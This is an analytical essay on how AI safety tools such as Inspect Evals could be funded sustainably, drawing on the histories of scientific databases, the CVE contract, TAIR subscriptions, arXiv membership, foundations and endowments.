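GenBank, the main American collection of gene sequences, belongs to the National Center for Biotechnology Information, a permanent government body that Congress created in 1988. The centre's own staff run the database and don't have to win a new grant every five years, although Congress still decides their budget annually.

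ELIXIR spreads the cost across countries. Preparations began in 2007, and the founding agreement took effect in late 2013. More than 20 countries now belong, along with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which hosts the central office near Cambridge. Every member is represented on the board and pays a fee based on its national income, so Germany pays far more than Estonia. The fees cover the central office and joint projects. Most of the databases are in national institutes, which ELIXIR calls nodes, and each country pays for its own.

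ELIXIR isn't part of the European Union, though it has won EU grants, including €19 million for a project that began in 2015. Norway, Switzerland and Israel are members, and Britain stayed in after it left the EU. If the agreement had been limited to EU members, ELIXIR would have lost Britain, one of its largest contributors.

ELIXIR also keeps a list of the databases that European biology most depends on. Outside reviewers consider how many people use a database, how well it works, and whether its legal and financial arrangements are sound. The European branch of the Protein Data Bank is on the list. Being listed brings little money directly, but a national institute can cite it to a finance ministry that is looking for savings.

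AI safety funders could copy a list like this cheaply. If they agreed on the 15 or 20 tools that matter most, and published who was paying for each and until when, a funding gap like the one at Inspect Evals in 2025 would be obvious months before the money ran out.

### How long scientific databases last

The Protein Data Bank is a poor guide to what usually happens to scientific databases, because people write about it for having lasted. *Longevity of Biological Databases* (Attwood, Agit and Ellis, 2015) followed 326 databases over 18 years. By the end, more than 60 per cent were dead, 14 per cent survived only as archives that nobody updated, and about a quarter were still active.

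Most of the surviving databases were important to the main work of the institutions that ran them and received core support, meaning money from the institution's regular budget. This support may have kept them alive, because a database that has it can get through a year without a grant. The pattern doesn't prove it, though, since institutions also prefer to support databases that are already doing well. Attwood and colleagues advise researchers and funders to think carefully before starting databases outside such institutions.

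These figures also allow a rough estimate of a grant-funded project's chance of survival. Suppose databases close only when a five-year grant ends. There are three renewals in 18 years, so for a quarter of the databases to remain, about 63 per cent must survive each renewal (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.25). Suppose instead that three countries each run a full copy of a database, with unrelated funders and the same one-in-four chance of survival for each copy. The chance that at least one copy is still active after 18 years rises to about 58 per cent. Real funders are not entirely unrelated, since a recession can affect all of them at once, but a surviving centre can also help to restart one that has closed.

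There is some evidence that databases tend to close when grants end. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* (Dowding, Dunne and colleagues, 2026) covers 118 open databases on fossils and the Earth's past. Nearly half became inactive within five years, a common length for a large research grant, and fewer than 15 per cent lasted ten. The rate of loss peaked at five years and again at 15 and 25. The figures for the longest survivors are less reliable, because the main text gives the share active for more than 15 years as 5 per cent, while the abstract implies about 15 per cent. The study excluded databases belonging to state museums and geological surveys, which probably have the steadiest support, so it mostly describes databases without a permanent host.

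*Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* covers 79 databases about the places on proteins where drugs and other molecules attach. Of these, 26 had no working website or download. A few of these closures did no harm because another database did the same job, but in many cases the information was gone and somebody would have to assemble it again.

Copies of a database help even when nobody planned for them. A Berlin museum hosted a database of fossil plankton that one expert maintained. The database had funding in only 16 of the years since 1990. A cyber attack on the museum cut off public access to it. Dowding and colleagues report that versions other people had stored elsewhere are now helping to restore the database.

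Neuronpedia, Inspect and the National Deep Inference Fabric all date from 2023 or later, so none has reached the age at which the fossil databases were most likely to close.

### Neurodata Without Borders

Brain researchers record the activity of neurons with many kinds of equipment, often home-made. Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) provides a standard format for these recordings, along with free software, which lets laboratories analyse each other's data. A consortium founded the project in 2014. The Kavli Foundation, a private charity, paid for most of the prototype, and NIH's BRAIN Initiative began supporting the project a few months before its full release in early 2019.

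The main BRAIN Initiative grant provided more than $1 million a year from 2021 until it ended on 28 February 2026. The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff* reports that the team had not found a replacement. Congress had more than halved one part of the initiative's budget in the 2023 financial year, and later cuts to another part made it harder for the team to win other grants from the same programme.

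NWB warned that its team would dissolve without new funding. It had good evidence of use, having counted more than 400 open datasets in its format and 231 publications that reused data. But Ashley Juavinett, a neurobiologist who wrote a textbook on using the datasets, told The Transmitter that researchers had put a lot of data into the format but were not yet making full use of it. A funder comparing grant proposals could reasonably have counted that against the project, though reuse is likely to come late, since the data must exist first.

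Funders continued to support some related work. The National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, a part of NIH, describes a project to develop AqNWB, software that lets laboratory equipment record directly in the format. The Kavli Foundation's *Kavli Announces 2025 NeuroData Discovery Grant Recipients* lists grants for new analyses of existing data. Both depend on someone maintaining the format, and that maintenance has lost its main grant. Oliver Rübel, one of the project's leaders, compares the format to a road that will stay usable for a while, although "we're not filling potholes anymore".

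TransformerLens and Inspect Evals would face the same problem under an ordinary research grant. Reviewers at a science agency judge proposals mainly by what the work will discover. By that standard, a plan to study deception in a new model is stronger than a plan to answer bug reports within three days, even if the study can't go ahead unless somebody fixes the bugs.

### The CVE contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives every publicly known software security flaw its own number, so an antivirus company, a hospital's IT department and a government agency can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list under a contract with the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). By 2025 the list had been running for about 25 years.

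On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding for the CVE list of software flaws would lapse the next day. The existing list would stay online, but MITRE would stop adding new flaws, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025). That would have made the list less useful every day, since attackers often go after flaws that are only days old. That night, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE Project's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million.

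A tool can therefore be essential to governments and companies worldwide and still come within hours of losing its funding. The US government could easily afford the contract and CISA called the list a priority, but CISA had paid for it out of whatever remained after other programmes. Pete Allor, a member of the list's advisory board, describes this arrangement in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) and says he understands that the list now has guaranteed money in CISA's budget.

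The new contract is secret. MITRE has refused to show it even to a board member who asked repeatedly, so outsiders can't tell how long the guarantee lasts or how CISA will judge the work. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* on a proposal to write the agency's role into law, which would make it harder for a future official to let the contract lapse by accident. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The same tension would arise with a law about AI evaluations. If legislators had required the government in 2024 to maintain a particular benchmark, the top models might all have had nearly perfect scores on it two years later.

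The scare also led others to prepare for the list shutting down. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own system for identifying flaws, and one security company reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. These are sensible precautions, but if several systems become widely used, people will have to check whether two numbers refer to the same flaw. Rival versions of Inspect would cause a similar problem, because evaluators could no longer assume that two scores on the same test were comparable.

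### How steady the money would be

The British government has been a steady funder by the standards of AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's 2025 spending plans allocated £240 million to the institute, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. A charity that depends on one donor's shares could rarely promise that much.

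But funding an institute doesn't guarantee funding for its tools. Inspect Evals lacked £37,000 for three months in autumn 2025. Over a year that would come to £148,000, or about 0.2 per cent of £66 million, yet the institute didn't provide the £37,000. The Treasury says the new money is for testing, research and technical standards. Maintaining Inspect could count as any of these, but a manager could also spend the whole sum on testing new models.

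The United States is trying to turn its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot into a permanent programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and other agencies launched the pilot in January 2024, and NSF says it has supported more than 600 research teams. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* invited proposals by February 2026 for a single $35 million award to run an operations centre. The centre would plan the service, coordinate its partners and build one website where researchers could access the whole service.

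If that award lasted five years, it would come to $7 million a year, almost exactly what the US centre of the Protein Data Bank got from 2019. It would pay for an organisation to run the service, but government agencies and companies would still have to contribute much of the computing. The organisation's role may grow later if NSF has the money. A place in NAIRR would help a safety tool mainly by providing GPUs, and somebody else would have to pay the tool's maintainers.

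A good record doesn't guarantee renewal either. In 2020 NSF chose a group of seven universities, led by the University of Oklahoma, as one of its first AI institutes and gave it about $20 million over five years to work on weather forecasting. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that NSF then declined to fund a second term, without making its reasons clear. The institute's director said the decision "destroys" it. The group had more warning than MITRE, since it got an extra year to spend what was left of the first grant.

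### Independence from any one payer

The Protein Data Bank is the best funding model. Three American agencies share the cost of one centre, and other governments and charities pay for the others. The American agencies are only partly independent of each other because one president or Congress can cut funding from all three, so the foreign partners offer better protection.

Inspect has much less protection, because ministers set up the AI Security Institute without an Act of Parliament and can shrink or merge it without one. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) warned that political support for the institute had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. The charity, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had just granted $100,000 to a think tank to defend the institute, so it had a reason to emphasise the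 danger. The Treasury's October announcement raised the institute's budget by £120 million, but another announcement could cut it by as much.

The institute changed in other ways in the same few months. Its website places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by September 2026 the AI minister was working from the Cabinet Office and a department that also covers business and trade. Later that month, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would step back from that full-time role for personal reasons and become vice-chair. These changes need not affect Inspect, but a maintainer may lose the official who understood why the software mattered.

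A foreign government can also interfere. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute got its access back after 17 days. It had no legal power to demand the models and relies on the companies' goodwill. Neither a larger budget nor a perfectly maintained evaluation framework would have helped. The institute could still have used Inspect to test models that were already public, but too late to warn a company before release.

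### Speed

Public money usually arrives slowly. ELIXIR took about six years to get from its preparatory phase to a working agreement. NAIRR had been running for two years when proposals to manage its operations centre were due. Either process would be too slow for a safety tool that needs a new maintainer next month, and a benchmark would probably no longer be useful by the time countries had negotiated a treaty about it.

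But a public body can act quickly once it has staff and a budget. Inspect has frequent releases, for example, and the Protein Data Bank publishes new structures every week, even though its funders decide on its grant only about once every five years. Deciding who gets the money is the slow part. A government can reduce the effect of that delay by giving a maintainer several years of funding and letting the maintainer decide what to fix.

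Some problems with purchasing rules remain even under a long contract, such as the VAT requirement that cut Arcadia's budget in 2025. A government that wanted to use outside maintainers could reserve a small sum for emergencies and let one official approve payments of up to, say, £50,000. A payment of that size would have more than covered Arcadia's shortfall for the quarter.

### Hazardous data

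Making some safety data as open as the Protein Data Bank would be a mistake. The archive is very hard to lose because anyone can copy it. But some safety data contains instructions for a biological weapon, and free copying would give those instructions to people who want to build one.

The European Genome-phenome Archive holds data that biologists can't publish, such as genetic and health records from participants in medical research. A researcher who wants access applies to a committee, which checks the purpose of the study and decides whether to grant it. Since 2022 several countries have also kept such records in national archives that share a catalogue, so a researcher abroad can find out that a dataset exists without the records leaving the country.

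A similar network could look after secret safety tests. Each government would hold its own most dangerous material and tell the others what that material covers, and two or three of them would hold encrypted copies of the less dangerous tests. Approved genetics researchers can generally work with the records themselves, but the custodian of a secret AI test should run it for other people and return only the scores. A leak of weapons data could also hurt many more people than a leak of one study's medical records.

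A government institute that holds this material can have secure buildings, vet its staff and work with the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, whom the AI Security Institute lists as interim director, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But officials used to secrecy may classify more than they need to. If they classified the scoring rules as well as the dangerous answers, outsiders could not check for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. A cleared reviewer from outside the institute would have to check the tests instead and publish at least a summary of the faults.

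### Whether regulators will pay for the tools they need

Governments increasingly have to test AI models themselves. The EU's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the most capable models on 2 August 2026. In June President Trump had ordered US agencies to evaluate such models for hacking ability before release, and developers were to give them up to 30 days of early access. A regulator can't rely entirely on the companies' own results, and if it fines a company over a failed test, the company's lawyers will look for faults in the testing software. The regulator therefore needs reliable evaluation tools and records of how they worked.

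Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect could become the standard framework for regulators, testing companies and AI developers, though they expect this to require sustained government support. New testing companies would save money by not building their own framework, and British ones would have an advantage because they already know the software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the British industry for checking AI systems could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. Maintaining Inspect Evals would cost a tiny fraction of even a hundredth of that amount.

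This is a strong argument that the tools are useful to governments, but not that governments will pay for them. Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month project to test whether AI models manipulate people, on behalf of the EU's AI Office. It gave another $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, whose standard format for test results the US government's CAISI has adopted. In both cases, private donors paid for work that regulators wanted. Regulators can free ride just as university groups can, and a small agency with a deadline may have no choice but to do so.

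Regulators also need only some of the tools. An official who has to decide whether a model is too good at hacking needs a maintained hacking test, somewhere to run it and a reliable log, but may never open an interpretability library such as TransformerLens. If governments paid only for what the law requires them to test, TransformerLens would still depend on charity, and so would tests for risks that legislators have not yet thought of.

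The other reply is that a government is also a single funder. Inspect would not be much safer if the British government replaced a charity as its only source of money, since an election or a budget crisis can end a government's support just as a fall in share prices can end a donor's. A government also has reasons to influence the tests. It may want to attract AI companies and so prefer not to embarrass them, or it may care a lot about cyber attacks and very little about whether models deceive their users.

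Funding from several governments would be safer than funding from one. Inspect Evals would cost £360,000 a year at the staffing level Arcadia wanted. If the ten members of the NAAIMES measurement network split that equally, each would pay £36,000 a year. They could also divide the reviewing, as the Protein Data Bank's centres do, with Japan maintaining one group of tests, for example, and Canada another.

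Since the software is free, any member could refuse to pay and keep using it. ELIXIR gives countries a reason to join by letting members decide how to spend the joint budget, and an agreement on Inspect Evals could similarly let the paying governments choose which tests the maintainers repair first. A government that later pulled out would lose that vote, and the other nine would each have to pay another £4,000 a year.

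## Funding by users, companies and endowments

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), a database for plant biologists, has been funded by subscriptions since 2014. Charging for access limits free riding. Maintainers of other shared tools ask users for voluntary fees, seek company sponsors, or use the returns from an invested fund.

### Subscription: TAIR

TAIR gathers what biologists know about the genes of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that thousands of laboratories study. Its curators, trained biologists, read new papers and record the findings in a standard format. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding this work in 1999, and Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price* reports that the funding was at one point $1.6 million a year. In 2009 NSF decided to phase out the funding over four years. Many users wrote letters supporting TAIR, but NSF policy kept officials from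 reading them until after the decision, according to Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions*.

TAIR first tried voluntary sponsorship from companies. *Sustainable funding for biocuration*, by TAIR staff (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016), describes the results and concludes that voluntary money always lags behind compulsory fees and rewards free riders. TAIR also decided against charging researchers to submit data, because its own curators enter most of it. In 2013 its last four employees founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and prepared to charge for access.

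Each university's price depended on its share of TAIR's total use, with discounts for large buyers. Size would have been a poor basis for pricing, since Dartmouth College used TAIR far more than the much larger Florida State University did. Phoenix Bioinformatics' *TAIR Funding* now lists four price bands, the lowest for fewer than 1,000 paid page views a year and the highest for 10,000 or more. People whose university doesn't subscribe can buy units of use. According to Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Individual Subscription FAQ*, 300 units cost $500, or $200 for a first purchase. Opening a gene's page takes one unit, and downloading a recent data file takes 25.

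Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 annually, a little over half of the old $1.6 million grant. Universities and other nonprofit institutions supplied 55 per cent of this income, governments 27 per cent, companies 16 per cent and individuals 2 per cent. About 98 per cent of the institutions renewed. If that rate held for ten years, 82 per cent of the original institutions would still be paying, which very few grants can match.

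The number of institutions has since grown from 146 to 220, while the number of companies has fallen from ten to five, according to *Recent major changes to TAIR* by Reiser, Proia and colleagues (2026). The income has paid for a new website and for coordinating a new edition of the plant's genome, which had no grant of its own. Curators still work more slowly than they did at the peak of NSF funding. Some of the income is secure for several years. The University of California's *Fifth Amendment to the TAIR Subscription Agreement*, for example, extends its subscription to March 2029, with the price rising 3 per cent a year.

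The paywall seems to have done little harm to access. Anyone can download TAIR's curated data once it is a year old, and registered users get 50 free units a year. Teachers and institutions in poorer countries can apply for free access. Visits fell about 2 per cent, from 401,471 in 2013 to 392,242 in the same autumn weeks of 2015, while page views rose. These are TAIR's own figures, and they can't show how many researchers gave up on a question after hitting the paywall.

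Reiser and colleagues warn that other databases may not be able to copy the model. TAIR was well established, had users worldwide and did a job nobody else did. A new database might stop growing if it charged, and a small one might never collect enough.

Subscriptions would raise two further difficulties for Inspect Evals. Its open licence would let any subscriber republish each new release for everyone else. The maintainers could change the licence for future releases, but a year's delay before free release would do more damage than it does at TAIR, because year-old test software may not run with current models, whereas a year-old description of a plant gene is usually still right.

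Subscriptions suit a hosted service better, because the operator controls who can use it. Neuronpedia could charge heavy users for experiments that need a GPU and keep its stored pages free. The holder of a secret test set could charge for each model it tests.

### Voluntary membership: arXiv

The website arXiv holds more than three million research papers, many of them posted before a journal accepted them. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991 and moved it to Cornell University in 2001. Since 1 July 2026 it has belonged to arXiv, Inc., an independent nonprofit with its own board. Cornell and the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and science, set up the new organisation and will keep a formal role in it for up to five years.

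Money was one reason for the move. Physics Today (2026) reports that arXiv spent about $6.7 million in the 2025 financial year and ran a deficit of $297,000. Cornell's technology campus had been covering such deficits but could no longer afford to. Some organisations in Europe and Asia were also reluctant to give money to an American university without being sure it would reach arXiv. Science (2026) reports that the biology and medicine sites bioRxiv and medRxiv had left their parent laboratory for similar reasons.

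Universities and laboratories can support arXiv by becoming members. *Membership* lists annual fees of $5,000 for the 100 institutions that submit the most papers, $2,500 for the next 400 and $1,000 for the rest, though arXiv guaranteed these rates only until 2024. Members get usage statistics, public thanks and the chance to serve in arXiv's governance. They don't get better access, because everyone can read and submit papers for free.

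Even if all of the top 500 institutions joined at those rates, their fees would total $1.5 million, or 22 per cent of arXiv's 2025 spending. Reiser and colleagues put the share that fees actually covered in 2016, when arXiv was smaller, at about a third. Membership fees also cover nearly a third of the budget of the Public Knowledge Project (PKP), which makes free software for running academic journals.

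Much of arXiv's other money comes from large donors, chiefly the Simons Foundation, which has supported it since 2011 and has committed to at least five more years. Companies also contribute, and *Our Supporters* lists Google among the sponsors. The new organisation has already raised enough to cover its first three years. Membership has kept arXiv open to everyone but has never covered all its costs, even though physicists and AI researchers use the site every day. A safety tool with a few dozen institutional users probably couldn't cover its costs through membership either.

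### Foundations with company sponsors

NumFOCUS is an American charity that supports open-source scientific software, including NumPy and pandas, which much AI research code depends on. It offers its projects small grants to make software easier to use or speed up a major release, and introduces project leaders to possible company sponsors. The grants are too small to pay a maintainer's salary, so projects still have to find most of their income from other sources.

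The Linux Foundation is much richer. Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project* reports that the foundation had revenue of about $311 million in 2025, including $133 million from memberships and donations and $84 million from services to projects. Its top corporate members have typically paid $500,000 a year each. The foundation spent only $8.41 million, about 3 per cent of its total spending, on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

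The kernel can manage on this because chip makers, cloud companies and other businesses employ most of the people who write it. Safety tools already get some of this help, for instance when METR's engineers improve Inspect. The help costs the project nothing, but employers pay for the repairs they themselves need, so dull shared work can still go undone. For example, large technology companies all relied on XZ Utils, the compression program in which an attacker planted a backdoor, but left its maintenance to one volunteer.

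A safety tool could join a foundation like this instead of starting its own. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes its new foundation for AI agents as a chance to bring industry leaders together early and agree on shared standards. Joining would suit software such as Inspect, since every AI company benefits if Inspect connects to models reliably. An alignment audit would be a poorer fit because the companies being audited would be paying members of the foundation.

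Organisations that support open source also need steady funding. Andrew Nesbitt, who has spent about a decade building tools that track open-source packages, argued in 2026 that these organisations have the same funding problem as maintainers, and often a worse one, because a maintainer at least produces software that people want to use. Nesbitt's first tool, Libraries.io, changed hands when its hosting bills became too high for one person. The second, ecosyste.ms, depends on a series of grants and contracts, each covering a year or two of server costs. Nesbitt made the argument while announcing the Software Stewardship Lab, a Scottish nonprofit that will also be looking for sponsors.

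Two larger organisations have also had trouble. The Python Software Foundation paused its grants in 2025 after reaching the year's limit early. The GNOME Foundation's *Foundation Budget Report* says the charity, which supports a free desktop for Linux, has cut a staff post so that its recurring income covers its recurring costs. The Linux Foundation is the exception because some of the world's richest companies make their money on computers that run Linux, and they do not yet depend on any safety tool in the same way.

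### Endowments

An endowment is a fund whose owner invests it and spends a small part each year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an online reference work, chose an endowment instead of subscriptions, so it is free to read and its editors don't have to ask anyone to renew a grant. University libraries made one-off contributions toward a planned fund of about $4 million, and a US government agency matched some of them. Drawing 4 per cent a year from a fund of that size would provide $160,000, enough to pay a small staff.

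An endowment keeps its value if its returns after inflation are at least as large as the percentage withdrawn each year. A tool that costs *C* a year therefore needs an endowment of *C* divided by that percentage, which is 25 times the annual cost at 4 per cent or about 33 times at 3 per cent.

An early loss can do lasting damage to an endowment. If a fund loses 30 per cent of its value in the first year, a 4 per cent draw will pay for 30 per cent less work. To keep spending the same amount, the owner would have to draw 5.7 per cent of what is left, which is more than most funds can expect to earn after inflation. A safety charity endowed with AI shares would be wise to sell most of them quickly, because many of its other donors may hold the same shares.

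An endowment also outlasts the usefulness of most safety tools. Unlike encyclopedia articles on Aristotle, today's tests of AI hacking ability will not need upkeep in 2060. A donor could address this by endowing the upkeep of evaluation software in general and letting the trustees choose which tools to support.

### The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure

Several organisations that run shared services for researchers have agreed on how such services should handle money. The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure, known as POSI, began as a blog post in 2015. In the current version, POSI (2025), three of the principles bear directly on whether a tool lasts:

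- Recurring income should pay for recurring costs, and organisations should use short-term grants only for work that has an end.
- The governing body should set a policy for a financial reserve, with a minimum and a maximum.
- The organisation should publish a "living will", which explains how it would transfer its assets, services and staff or close down, and what kind of successor would be acceptable.

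Under the principles, organisations should also aim for a surplus, reduce their dependence on a few people, and deposit copies of their code and data with an outside archive.

Fifteen organisations had adopted POSI by 2023, including Crossref, which registers permanent links for research papers. Crossref's *POSI 2.0 feedback* notes that its board voted to adopt the principles in 2020. DataCite, which does a similar job for datasets, and Europe PMC, a database of life sciences papers, have also adopted them. Adoption is easy because an organisation can sign up before it meets any of the principles. Each adopter then assesses itself in public, so others can see whether it makes progress. In *Comments on Proposed POSI 2.0 Revisions*, Bilder (2025), who helped write the principles, calls them a "Ulysses Pact", a promise people make now because they expect to be tempted later.

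There is little evidence about whether adopting the principles helps. The Barcelona Declaration's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports on a webinar where four adopters said the principles had influenced their planning, finances or governance. The most concrete result came from Europe PMC, which added 256 million citations to its records thanks to open data available through Crossref. That is a good argument for open data, but it doesn't show that a reserve or a living will keeps a service running. Nobody appears to have compared adopters with similar organisations that didn't sign. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because an organisation with steady fees, like Crossref, can follow these principles much more easily than one that depends on grants.

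The reasoning behind these rules is still sound. Arcadia breaks the rule about recurring costs by using bridge funding for routine repairs, but an organisation can follow that rule only if someone provides enough recurring income.

POSI also recommends earning money from services, not from data. But TAIR charges for its newest data and has kept running for more than twelve years after its grant ended, so maintainers should probably treat POSI's principle as a preference. For secret test sets, POSI accepts limits on openness for security reasons but calls for a written policy on what happens to sensitive data when another organisation takes over. Few owners of safety tests have published such a policy.

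### The cost of keeping Inspect Evals going

Arcadia Impact wanted £360,000 a year for about three full-time staff on Inspect Evals. Twenty members paying £18,000 each could cover that, as could a £9 million endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year.

The £18,000 membership fee is high for research infrastructure. At the exchange rate implied in Arcadia's appeal, it is about $24,000, nearly five times arXiv's top standard fee. If members paid $5,000 each, Inspect Evals would need almost 100 of them.

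The £360,000 covers only staff, so both sums also leave out several other costs. The fuller budget below uses Arcadia's figure for staff and invented but plausible figures for the rest.

| Yearly cost | Membership | Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Three full-time staff | £360,000 | £360,000 |
| Running AI models to check tests | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Half a post to recruit and bill members | £60,000 | – |
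| Building up a six-month reserve over five years | £46,000 | – |
| Total | £506,000 | £400,000 |
| Money needed | £25,300 from each of 20 members | £10 million |

VAT could add 20 per cent for members that can't reclaim it. If five of the twenty members refused to pay, the other fifteen would owe about £33,700 each, and some might leave too. If salaries rose 3 per cent a year and the fee stayed the same, the fee would buy 14 per cent less staff time after five years. The University of California's agreement with TAIR avoids this by raising the price every year.

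The budget covers only one collection of tests, not Inspect itself, TransformerLens or any of Neuronpedia's GPUs. It also assumes that three people will still be enough as the collection grows.

A fund that spends everything over ten years would be much cheaper than an endowment. If it earned 4 per cent a year after inflation, about £3.4 million would provide £400,000 at the start of each year. That is roughly a third of the £10 million an endowment would need, and about two and a half times the average public grant that Coefficient Giving made for AI safety in 2025. Ten years is also a more realistic planning period for software that tests AI models.

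### AI companies as paying members

Twenty members paying £25,300 each would be hard to find without AI companies. Arcadia names the UK AI Security Institute, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's CAISI as users of Inspect Evals. Some nonprofit members would pay their fees out of grants from the same few donors. An AI company could easily pay the fee, but might want influence over how its own models are tested.

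MLCommons, the membership body that runs the AILuminate safety test, already works this way. Its members include companies whose models it has graded, such as Google and Meta. The arrangement grew out of its speed tests for AI hardware, where rival chip makers all want fair rules and watch one another for cheating.

That rivalry protects a safety test from favouring one company. It does less to stop members from agreeing on a test that is easy for all of them or avoiding a subject that would embarrass the whole industry. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether AILuminate was too lenient, because its official prompts and judging models are secret.

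Companies in other industries have paid for judgements of their own products. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could switch agencies if they expected a poor rating. Many securities with the highest rating later lost most of their value.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has a better record. The US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers have shared its core costs since 1980, and neither chooses its findings. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed a Harvard study linking air pollution to earlier deaths. Many of the companies that had helped pay for the reanalysis did not welcome the result.

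These cases suggest some rules for how companies should fund AI testing. A company should pay into a common fund, with a fee that depends on its size and not on which tests it takes or how it scores. It should pay several years in advance, so that it can't withhold the next payment after a bad result. The testers should decide which models to test and when to publish. Companies could point out factual errors before publication but should have no vote on the result. The contracts should be public.

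The testing body should also limit how much of its income comes from one company. If the limit is 15 per cent and the body has a six-month reserve, the reserve can replace the largest payer's money for more than three years. This protection is weaker if several AI companies stop paying at the same time, as they might after a fall in their share prices.

Even good rules can't solve every problem, because an AI company still controls access to its unreleased models. Anthropic gave up control of Petri, for example, but it still decides who can test its next model and when.

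Company involvement poses less risk to the EvalEval Coalition, because its main product is a format for recording test results, not a grade. Founders Pledge describes it as a 400-member group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI. The shared format makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. It could also make it a little harder for companies to steer results, since a company that publishes its results in full can't hide using more favourable settings than its rivals.

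The coalition's $63,000 grant pays for Eval Cards, a public website where people can read and compare results. That is about $160 for each of the coalition's 400 members, which is very cheap for something a US government body uses in part. But the website will need new results and repairs for as long as people rely on it, which a single grant doesn't pay for. The hosts may absorb the cost if it stays small. Otherwise the coalition will have to ask for another grant or find out how many members would pay a fee.

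### How well each arrangement fits safety tools

No arrangement does well on all four of the qualities that matter most for a safety tool.

| | Steady money | Independence from any one payer | Speed | Hazardous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Good, if users have no substitute | Good with many subscribers | Slow to set up | Possible, with separate vetting |
| Voluntary membership | Usually covers only part of the cost | Depends on who pays the rest | Slow to recruit members | Needs a separate custodian |
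| Foundation with company sponsors | Good while companies need the tool | Weak for tests of sponsors' models | Fairly quick to join | Poor fit with open projects |
| Endowment | Best, after the money arrives | Best, if donors give up control | Slow to raise, quick to spend | Good, with a secure host |

Steady income from many payers can still depend on a single source of funds. Most of TAIR's income comes from universities and governments, and Reiser and colleagues acknowledge that its future depends on a well-funded research system. Deep cuts to science budgets in several countries would reduce many subscriptions at once. But TAIR's payers are spread around the world, while much of the money for AI safety depends on the share prices of a few American companies.

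None of these arrangements could be set up in time to save a tool that runs out of money next month. TAIR had about four years between NSF's decision and the end of its grant, and still had to build its own system for controlling access. An endowment can pay a bill within days once it exists, but raising £10 million for one might take years. A maintainer short of money would have to rely on a reserve or a fast donor such as Manifund.

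Ability to pay is a poor test for access to hazardous data. A subscription system can check a user's identity, as TAIR does by asking individual users to link an account with ORCID, a register of researchers, but someone who wants dangerous material can also have a verified name and a credit card. A custodian funded by fees loses money each time it refuses an applicant, which gives it a reason to approve doubtful ones. An endowed custodian can refuse applicants without losing income, so the most dangerous test sets are probably the best use for an endowment, even though general evaluation software has more users.
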